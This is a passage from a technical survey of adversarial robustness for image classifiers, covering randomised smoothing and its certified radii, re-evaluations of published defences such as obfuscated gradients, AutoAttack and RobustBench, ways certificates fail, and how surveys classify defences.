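At a perturbation size of 2/255, mixing adversarial examples into training added about nine points of certified accuracy and at least ten points of clean accuracy over IBP. At 8/255, the best ReLU network is only half a point ahead of well-tuned IBP, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on large perturbations has stalled. SortNet outperforms both at 8/255, which suggests that changing the architecture can still help.

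The differences between the newest methods are too small to rank them reliably. AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 0.48 and 0.32 points, while Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining the same configuration with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of up to 0.5. They also report that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. They did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images. The results were almost always worse, so the published figures are probably too high. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, since they set aside a fifth of the training data for validation.

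The certificates are no longer the main weakness of these networks. At 8/255, AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could add less than a point. At 2/255 it could add about three. The 8/255 network's adversarially trained teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, so certified training lowered clean accuracy by nearly 20 points but true robust accuracy by at most about six. Most of the gap to RobustBench's top network, which has 73.71% robust accuracy, must have other causes, such as that network's much greater size and larger training set.

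## How can random noise yield a proof of robustness?

The verifiers in the previous section follow the attacker's options through every layer, so large networks soon become too much for them. Randomised smoothing doesn't look at the weights at all. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, counts the answers and derives a guarantee from the counts. If $f$ is the network, or "base classifier", the smoothed classifier is

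$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every value of the image. The guarantee covers only $g$, so the network $f$ may be as fragile as before.

A proof is possible because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the attacker moves the image by an $L_2$ distance of 0.1. The old and new clouds overlap by 92%, however many pixels the image has, so no class's share of the copies can change by more than eight percentage points. If the network labels 90% of the original's noisy copies "cat", it must give that label to at least 82% of the attacked image's copies, whatever its architecture. Research on the method has largely aimed to calculate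 more exactly how far the attacker can move the image before the guarantee fails.

### From differential privacy to a tight radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed the first bound from a different field. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without exposing anybody in it. It requires enough randomness that altering one record barely changes the distribution of results. Their defence, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. For any two images $x$ and $x'$ within the attack budget, and any set $S$ of outputs, the randomised network $A$ must satisfy

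$$\Pr[A(x) \in S] \le e^{\beta}\,\Pr[A(x') \in S] + \gamma.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, and the network's average scores are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck". An attack can then lower the first score to no less than 0.81 and raise the second to no more than 0.12, so the label stays the same. In general, the prediction $k$ is safe if

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\beta}\max_{i\neq k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\beta})\gamma.$$

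PixelDP can add its noise to the image or after one of the network's early layers. In the second case, the designer must limit how much the layers before the noise can amplify a perturbation, and scale the noise to match. The later layers need no analysis, since no calculation on a differentially private result can undo the guarantee. This let Lecuyer and colleagues certify an Inception network on ImageNet, which they believed had not been done before with a certified defence.

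Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius from the same noise. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Passing two noise clouds through a network cannot increase their divergence, and changing the most common label requires a certain minimum. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, the label is safe up to an $L_2$ distance of

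$$\sup_{\rho>1}\; \sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{\rho}\ln\Big(1-p_A-p_B+2\big(\tfrac12(p_A^{1-\rho}+p_B^{1-\rho})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}\Big)},$$

where $\rho$ is the order of the divergence, which the certifier may choose freely.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the exact answer, and it is much simpler:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

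The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. For the same noise and probabilities, the Rényi bound gives 0.52, and the PixelDP bound, in the form that Cohen and colleagues derive, gives 0.20, so it proves less than a third of the radius that holds.

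### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof uses only the fact that $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of $x$ "cat". It must therefore hold for every classifier that fits this fact, including the one whose share of "cat" labels would fall the most when the attacker shifts the noisy copies by $\delta$.

That worst classifier has to place its 90% somewhere. It does the most damage if it answers "cat" where the new cloud is thin compared with the old one, and "truck" where the new cloud is relatively dense. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the densities at a point $z$ is

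$$\frac{\text{new density}}{\text{old density}} = \exp\Big(\frac{\delta^{\top} z}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}\Big),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the attack. The worst "cat" region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, which mathematicians call a half-space. (The general rule behind this step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.)

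The rest is one-dimensional arithmetic. After the attack, the probability of "cat" is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With the same numbers as before, an attack of length 0.4 leaves at least 68% of the copies labelled "cat". This lower bound falls to 50% at a length of 0.64, the radius from the formula. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary could have the same probabilities and fail just beyond that point.

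The linear cat classifier has such a boundary, and its cat with a score of 0.9 lies an $L_2$ distance of 1.62 from it. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier outputs "cat" about 99.94% of the time, which the formula converts to a certified radius of 1.62, the full distance to the boundary. Smoothing adds no robustness here, however, because the smoothed version of a linear classifier gives the same labels as the original. This agrees with the earlier finding that noise does little for such a classifier.

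For deep networks, the true radius can be much larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that never changes its label, yet its certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, which has a probability of at most $\alpha = 0.001$ of exceeding the true value. It assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which reduces the radius only a little because most of that probability usually goes to a single class. The radius then simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the lower bound used for $p_A$. If the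 bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

For the same proportion of "cat" labels, more samples give a larger radius. If 900 of 1,000 copies are labelled "cat" and $\sigma = 0.5$, the lower bound is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the bound is almost 0.90 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 it would be if the probability were known to be exactly 0.90.

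A finite sample also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies receive the same label, the data allow only the conclusion that $p_A$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius cannot exceed

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With 100,000 copies, the cap on the certified radius is about $3.8\sigma$. Raising it to $4\sigma$ takes about 220,000 copies, and $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million. In an MNIST comparison in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), one training method at $\sigma = 0.25$, where the cap is 0.95, certifies 96.9% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results mistakenly attributes 19% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 to $\sigma = 0.5$, where the cap is 1.9. Their full results list that figure under $\sigma = 1$.

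More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy without an attack from 57% to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 37% to 33%, but the noisier classifier could certify some images at radii of 2.0 and above.

Unlike the proofs in the previous section, this guarantee is probabilistic, because it depends on random noise draws. The certification procedure may overestimate $p_A$ and report too large a radius. The deployed system may also misestimate $g$'s answer for a new image. This second risk is greatest near the edge of the certified region, where an attacker may be able to push the top class's probability down to 51%. A simple vote over 100 noisy copies would then return the wrong class nearly two times in five. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the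 vote is close, so it returns a label other than $g$'s at most once in a thousand runs. An attacker inside the certified radius may still be able to make it abstain often.

Hu and colleagues, whose Lipschitz networks compete with smoothing, argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes the method unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate requires significantly more noisy copies. But the increase can be smaller than this suggests. When every copy gets the same label, cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for a given radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to this rate, $\alpha$.

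The amount of computation is a more serious objection. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the picture, and it gave the right answer on 65% of test images and abstained on 12%. Using 10,000 copies increased the time to 15 seconds and reduced abstentions to 1%.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

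The theorem holds for any $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy images well. Ordinary networks do not, because they are trained on clean images, and in high dimensions noisy images look very different. Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. therefore trained their networks on noisy images.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, avoided the retraining by putting a denoiser $D$ in front of an existing classifier and smoothing the combination:

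$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(D(x+\eta)) = c\big].$$

The denoiser has an easier task here than in the input-denoising defences that adaptive attacks defeated. It has to remove only Gaussian noise that the defender added and whose distribution the defender knows. The attacker's perturbation can stay in the image, because the proof already allows for it. An attacker who differentiates through the denoiser gains nothing inside the certified radius, since the theorem treats the denoiser as part of the base classifier.

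Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image and others to preserve the label that the classifier gives that image, which is close to Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser. With a standard ImageNet network and an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 4% without a denoiser to 33% with one. It was 31% when they trained the denoiser on substitute networks, without access to the one they were protecting. A customer can therefore add the defence to a commercial image-recognition service, as Salman and colleagues did with four of them. Networks trained on noise still had higher certified accuracy, at about 50%.

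The missing part was a better denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model, as DiffPure had done without a proof. A diffusion model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{a}$ with noise of variance $1-a$, whereas smoothing adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to an unscaled image. The two match when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a}{a},$$

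so the defender finds the diffusion step with the right $a$, multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a}$ and passes it to the model. With $\sigma = 1$ on the model's own scale, for example, $a$ is one half.

The model then estimates the clean picture in a single step. DiffPure removes the noise over many steps, which produces sharper pictures that are less faithful to the original. Each step normally adds a little new noise, which destroys some information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with plausible details that may belong to another class. This added noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, a multi-step method with no added noise raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which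 reuses the same ImageNet models, also found that extra random steps lowered clean accuracy. Voting over five denoising runs per noisy copy raised certified accuracy but, surprisingly, reduced clean accuracy.

Diffusion models may do better than custom denoisers because they learn from many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained a model only on noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 60.1% of the denoised images correctly at that level. Training on three levels raised this to 68.1%, and training on the full range raised it to 72.3%.

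### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues compiled the following percentages from the original papers. DRT and Boosting each combine several networks. A dash means that no figure was reported for that radius.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, $L_2$ 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 33.0 | 16.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
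| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 60.0 | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| DRT (2021) | 52.2 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Boosting (2022) | 65.6 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing (2022) | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Each row combines results from different classifiers, because each figure comes from the noise level that did best at that radius. The clean accuracies belong to the classifiers in the 0.5 column. The diffusion system that certifies 29.5% at a radius of 2.0 has a clean accuracy of only 60.0%.

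At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion method beat the previous best by 14 points, with far higher clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues say it outperforms purpose-trained networks up to a radius of 2.0, but in their table DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. With 1,000 test images, gaps of one or two points are too small to mean much. At 3.0 the diffusion method is clearly behind, which they attribute to the model adding content that wasn't in the image when the noise is heavy.

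Some of the improvement may come from data, since the ImageNet classifier had trained on more images than its rivals. Carlini and colleagues checked this only on CIFAR-10, where a classifier without extra data certified 63.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 after a little further training on denoised images. A larger classifier with extra data certified 65.5%. The earlier methods in their comparison that used no extra data reached at most 60.4%, so extra data cannot explain the whole gain on CIFAR-10.

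These certificates also take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues report that the ImageNet denoiser and classifier take 1.5 seconds per image on a high-end processor, in batches of 32. The 10,000 noisy copies used for each certificate would take over four hours if that is the time for one copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

### Other norms and high dimensions

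An $L_2$ radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value over its whole range, or 1,000 values by about eight steps of 1/255 each. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so converting a certificate to $L_\infty$ divides the radius by $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 therefore applies only to $L_\infty$ changes of up to a third of one step. Covering RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an $L_2$ radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

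The problem is smaller for small images. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers 2.3/255, so the diffusion method's 65.5% certified accuracy at that radius also holds at 2/255. Its clean accuracy is 91.2%. The best certified training in the previous section reached a similar certified accuracy, 65.08%, with 79.21% on clean images. However, the smoothing system is much larger, used extra data and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Smoothing loses this advantage at 8/255, which requires a radius of 1.74. No smoothing method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison exceeds 39.8% certified accuracy even at a radius of 1.0, whereas SortNet reaches 40.39% at 8/255.

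Could a different kind of noise do better? For some norms it can. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, suits attackers limited by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. If $\lambda$ is the scale of the noise, Li, Wang and colleagues certify an $L_1$ radius of

$$-\lambda\,\ln(1 - p_A + p_B),$$

or $1.6\lambda$ for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. More generally, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the best shape for the noise from the set of changes the attacker may make, at least for images where the top class is barely ahead. For $L_1$ attacks the shape is a cube.

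For $L_\infty$, two results from 2020 suggest that no choice of noise will help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) considers noise drawn independently for each value. For any $L_p$ norm with $p > 2$, the largest radius it can certify shrinks with the number of values $d$ as

$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}},$$

which becomes $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $L_\infty$, and Gaussian noise is already about as good as any other in this respect. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They prove that any noise that protects every base classifier against $L_\infty$ changes of size $\epsilon$ must have a standard deviation of at least the order of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ on 99% of the values. They conclude that in large images the noise will eventually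 drown the content.

Higher resolution need not make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because a classifier can first average neighbouring pixels. Doubling the height and width of an image lets the defender double $\sigma$ with no loss of accuracy, which doubles the $L_2$ radius. The divisor $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, so the $L_\infty$ radius stays the same. But the problem is already serious for small images. For a 32-by-32 colour image, a budget of 8/255 requires an $L_2$ radius of $\epsilon\sqrt{d} = 1.74$, which is more than the whole range of a pixel from black to white.

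Both barriers apply to certificates that must hold for every possible base classifier, and researchers have tried to get round them by using more information or fewer dimensions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also measure the class probabilities under a second noise distribution. This rules out some of the worst-case classifiers, and under what they call mild assumptions the certified $L_2$ radius then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. If those assumptions hold for real networks, the converted $L_\infty$ radius would stop shrinking as images grow. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead assumes a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. This can enlarge the radius, but the method can no longer be applied to any network without examining its internals.

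*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first projects the image into a lower-dimensional space, which removes features that matter little for ordinary images but that an attacker could exploit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in a lower dimension. It cites a bound by Wu and colleagues under which even the $L_2$ radius is at most about $5/\sqrt{d}$ times the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise, however, that length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the bound is roughly $5\sigma$ at any resolution. Since 100,000 samples cannot certify more than $3.8\sigma$ anyway, this bound makes little difference in practice.

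## Do the classes predict which defences withstand attack?

Between 2017 and 2020, four large studies re-tested other researchers' defences. If the taxonomy's families predict which defences withstand attack, defences in some families should have lost their claimed accuracy much more often than defences in others.

### Four re-evaluations

The oldest study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), attacked all ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Detectors reject a suspicious image instead of trying to label it correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea.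 Nearly all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, on networks from 35 papers.

| Study | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | All evaded: 5 gave no extra robustness, 3 gave slightly more, 2 helped only on simple images |
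| *Obfuscated Gradients* | 9 defences | 6 broken completely, 1 partly; 2 kept their claims |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences | All 13 circumvented |
| Croce and Hein | 49 deterministic networks, plus 9 tests of randomised ones | Accuracy below the published figure in 48 of 49 and 9 of 9 |

One cannot simply add up these counts, because some defences, such as k-winners-take-all, appear in more than one study. The last row also uses a looser standard, since any drop counts, even Mądry and colleagues' fall from 47.04% to 44.04%. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the 49 deterministic networks and 30 points for eight. (The paper's introduction mentions two networks whose accuracy did not drop, but its results section gives only one, with a difference of 0.03 points.)

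### Survivors by family

The nine methods from 2018 are the easiest to sort. The accuracies below come from different datasets and budgets, so they are not a ranking of the defences.

| Family | Method | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | Thermometer encoding | 0 |
| | Guo and colleagues' transformations | 0 |
| | PixelDefend | 9 |
| | Defense-GAN | 55 |
| Randomisation | Activation pruning | 0 |
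| | Resizing and padding | 0 |
| Detection | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 5 |
| Adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues | 47 |
| | Cascade adversarial training | 15 |

Here the family predicts every outcome, since the claims for both adversarial training methods held up and those for the other seven defences did not. But the claim for cascade training, which adds adversarial examples made on an earlier network, held up mainly because its designers claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method achieves over 70%.

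The results in Croce and Hein's larger sample are more mixed. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks all used some form of adversarial training, and the best had 59.53% accuracy under attack. But some of the largest drops from claimed accuracy were also in this family. Feature scattering fell from 60.6% to 36.64%, and bilateral adversarial training fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Both variants had claimed accuracies above that of Mądry and colleagues' original network, but their measured accuracies were well below it.

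Adversarial training can also become less effective when combined with another defence. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers claimed 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several later combinations.

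These counts include almost no provable defences. The 2018 study deliberately left out two. But Croce and Hein did test a network trained for certification, and it was the most robust of their MNIST networks. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 93.96%, which is still above the verified bound. The distinction between heuristic and provable evidence therefore predicted which of the two claims about the network would hold.

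### Why detection is no easier

Researchers had turned to detectors partly because labelling attacked images correctly had proved hard. One of the ten designs gives the network an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of attacks by an opponent unaware of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the modified network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

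Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detection is as difficult as building a defence. The reason is that such a detector can be turned into a defence. Suppose a detector never rejects a clean image, and that for every change within a budget $\epsilon$, the system either raises an alarm or gives the right label. If an attacker has moved an image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the defence can search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for one the detector accepts, and return the label the system gives it. The search must succeed because the clean original is within range. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so the label is right.

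A perfect detector at 8/255 would therefore yield a classifier that is fully robust at 4/255. The search could take impossibly long, so the two tasks are not equally hard in practice. Still, anyone who claims a detector far better than the best robust classifiers is also implicitly claiming a breakthrough in classification, which is a good reason to first check the attack used to test the detector.

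### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients* attributes most of the failures to a property that several families share. A defence masks gradients if following them does not lead an attacker to adversarial examples. The paper speaks of "obfuscated gradients" when the design itself makes this unavoidable, and distinguishes three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
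- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as an optimisation loop that runs before the classifier.

BPDA handles the first kind, averaging over random draws handles the second, and a change of variables handles the third by avoiding differentiation through the loop.

By the paper's count, all seven defences that failed had obfuscated gradients and the two that held did not. One of the seven fits this pattern poorly, because its failure had little to do with obfuscated gradients. This defence, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (a measure of how an image's neighbours are spaced), missed adversarial images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even when the attacker ignored the detector.

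The property has an advantage over the family name because testers can look for it before they have a successful attack. The paper lists five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
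- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own tests, where adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An ensemble based on error-correcting codes showed the third sign, with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture grey. Its designers took the curve of accuracy against budget as evidence of genuine robustness. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to an unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. After removing it and making a few other improvements to the attack, they cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a claimed 57% to under 5%.

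The same signs appear within adversarial training, though they can't be inferred from the family name. Feature scattering kept 64.42% accuracy under a gradient attack on the usual cross-entropy loss, but 59.12% under a black-box attack and 37.29% under a gradient attack on a different loss.

Gradients do not explain every failure, though. A detector called The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change too much. Its designers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD had usable gradients but the wrong goal, because it made the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, and the detector picked this up. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

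$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of logits. The attacked image then looked to the detector like a normal member of the wrong class. With averaging over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate of false alarms on clean images.

Obfuscated gradients are therefore best treated as a reason to distrust a defence's measured accuracy. Defense-GAN and the diffusion purifiers show that the true accuracy can still be above zero.

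### What AutoAttack automates

Many poor evaluations came from badly chosen attack settings, so Croce and Hein designed attacks with almost no settings to tune. The first component, APGD, is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

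The second component changes the loss. Suppose the three largest logits are 3, 2 and 1, with the correct class first. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the correct class's probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero, and PGD stops working. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio avoids this:

$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{r - c}{t_1 - t_3}.$$

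Here $c$ is the correct class's logit, $r$ is the highest logit among the other classes, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example the loss is $(2-3)/(3-1) = -0.5$, and the multiplication does not change it.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with each loss, along with FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because a network can withstand one attack and fail under another. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the new loss. A k-winners-take-all network kept its full 79.28% accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack.

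Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but Tramèr and colleagues think adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the results for k-winners-take-all support their view. AutoAttack showed that the 52.4% robustness claimed for a k-winners-take-all network was too high, but its own estimate was also too high. Tramèr and colleagues broke a similar network almost completely with an attack that averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps in the network's loss.

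### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on AutoAttack. They also automated the check for one of the warning signs. If Square Attack lowers accuracy over 0.2 points further than the gradient attacks did, the program warns that the result may be unreliable.

The leaderboard's 2021 rules admit only classifiers that

- have, in general, non-zero gradients with respect to the input,
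- give the same output every time for the same input, and
- run no optimisation loop when they classify an image.

These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. They exclude colour rounding and thermometer encoding, random resizing and activation pruning, and Defense-GAN. Diffusion purifiers and randomised smoothing also fail the second rule, because they draw fresh noise. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard test works reliably on such defences, and that they preferred trustworthy results to an open contest. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them when better tests exist.

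The choice is sensible, but it limits how well the rankings can compare families of defence. In 2021 the best entries were all variants of adversarial training with PGD, and the rules had excluded most competing defences. The leaderboard can therefore show which adversarially trained network is best, but not whether adversarial training beats purification or randomisation. Croce and Hein's original study is better evidence on randomisation because it had no such rules. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its best randomised network kept 45.56% accuracy, 14 points less than the best deterministic one.

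RobustBench also omits certified accuracies, on the grounds that they often fall far below the true robust accuracy. It accepts networks trained for certification but ranks them only by their accuracy under attack.

Later work has mostly extended this approach rather than replaced it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) has a program choose the combination of attacks, using AutoAttack's components. In 2026 Bunzel still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark. Bunzel's comparison with ordinary networks and Auto-ART's tests in several norms both supplement it. A defence that breaks the entry rules must still be tested with a tailored attack. Even within the rules, MeanSparse showed apparent gains under AutoAttack that BPDA then erased.

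### The three classes that NIST considers resilient

In their 2025 report for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev and colleagues conclude that three classes of defence have "proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. The four re-evaluations support including adversarial training, although some variants failed badly. They provide little evidence on the other two, which rest on proofs. Randomised smoothing and random resizing both randomise the input, but smoothing is on NIST's list and resizing fell to 0% accuracy. The difference is that only smoothing has a proof, so grouping defences by their use of randomness is a poor guide to which ones withstand attack.

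The report notes that all three reduce accuracy and require more computation. It adds that formal verification supports only certain mathematical operations, so a network that uses others may be impossible to check. Vassilev and colleagues still regard building a classifier that is both accurate and resistant to evasion as an open problem.

### How a certificate can fail

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. A network that adds 100 million to 1 and then subtracts it again gets 0, while a verifier using exact arithmetic gets 1. Someone who supplies a network for certification could use such a step to hide behaviour from the verifier, and *SoK* reported this kind of flaw.

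In a network not designed to exploit rounding errors, these errors matter mainly when the margin is very close to zero. A verifier can guard against them by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It must also allow for the deployed network adding numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result.

An attacker can also exceed the certified budget and obtain a valid certificate for the wrong label, as Ghiasi and colleagues' attack does. For the linear cat classifier, changing every value by 16/255, twice the usual budget, is enough. This lowers the cat's score from 0.9 to about −1.03, so the classifier labels the image "truck". A further change of 8/255 could raise the score by at most 0.96, which would still leave it below zero, so the verifier correctly certifies "truck" at 8/255.

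## On what principles do surveys sort defences?

Ren and colleagues sort defences mostly by what they do, but put those that come with a proof in a separate branch. Other reviewers divide the field by the part of the system the defender changes, by when the defence acts, by its purpose, or by stages. These schemes suit different readers, and the choice affects whether someone looking for a guarantee will find the provable methods in one place, in several or nowhere.

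### By what the defender changes

Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, sort defences into three groups:

- Some change the training procedure, or change the input when the network is in use.
- Some modify the network itself, for example by adding layers or changing the loss.
- Some leave the network alone and attach an external model to it.

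The second and third groups are each subdivided into "complete" defences, which try to give an attacked image its correct label, and "detection only" defences, which just flag the image as attacked.

One of Akhtar's own defences, for example, is an add-on that protects against universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on almost any image. Extra layers in front of the classifier learn to alter an attacked image so that the classifier gives it the same label as the clean one. A separate detector examines their changes. If it finds signs of an attack, the classifier labels the altered image.

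This scheme helps people choose a defence because it shows what access each one requires. A hospital that has bought a classifier and cannot retrain it could look only at the third group, the add-ons. But it would then miss JPEG compression, which also needs no retraining. Akhtar and Mian put JPEG compression in the first group, as a change to the input, and feature squeezing in the third, although both filter the image before the classifier labels it.

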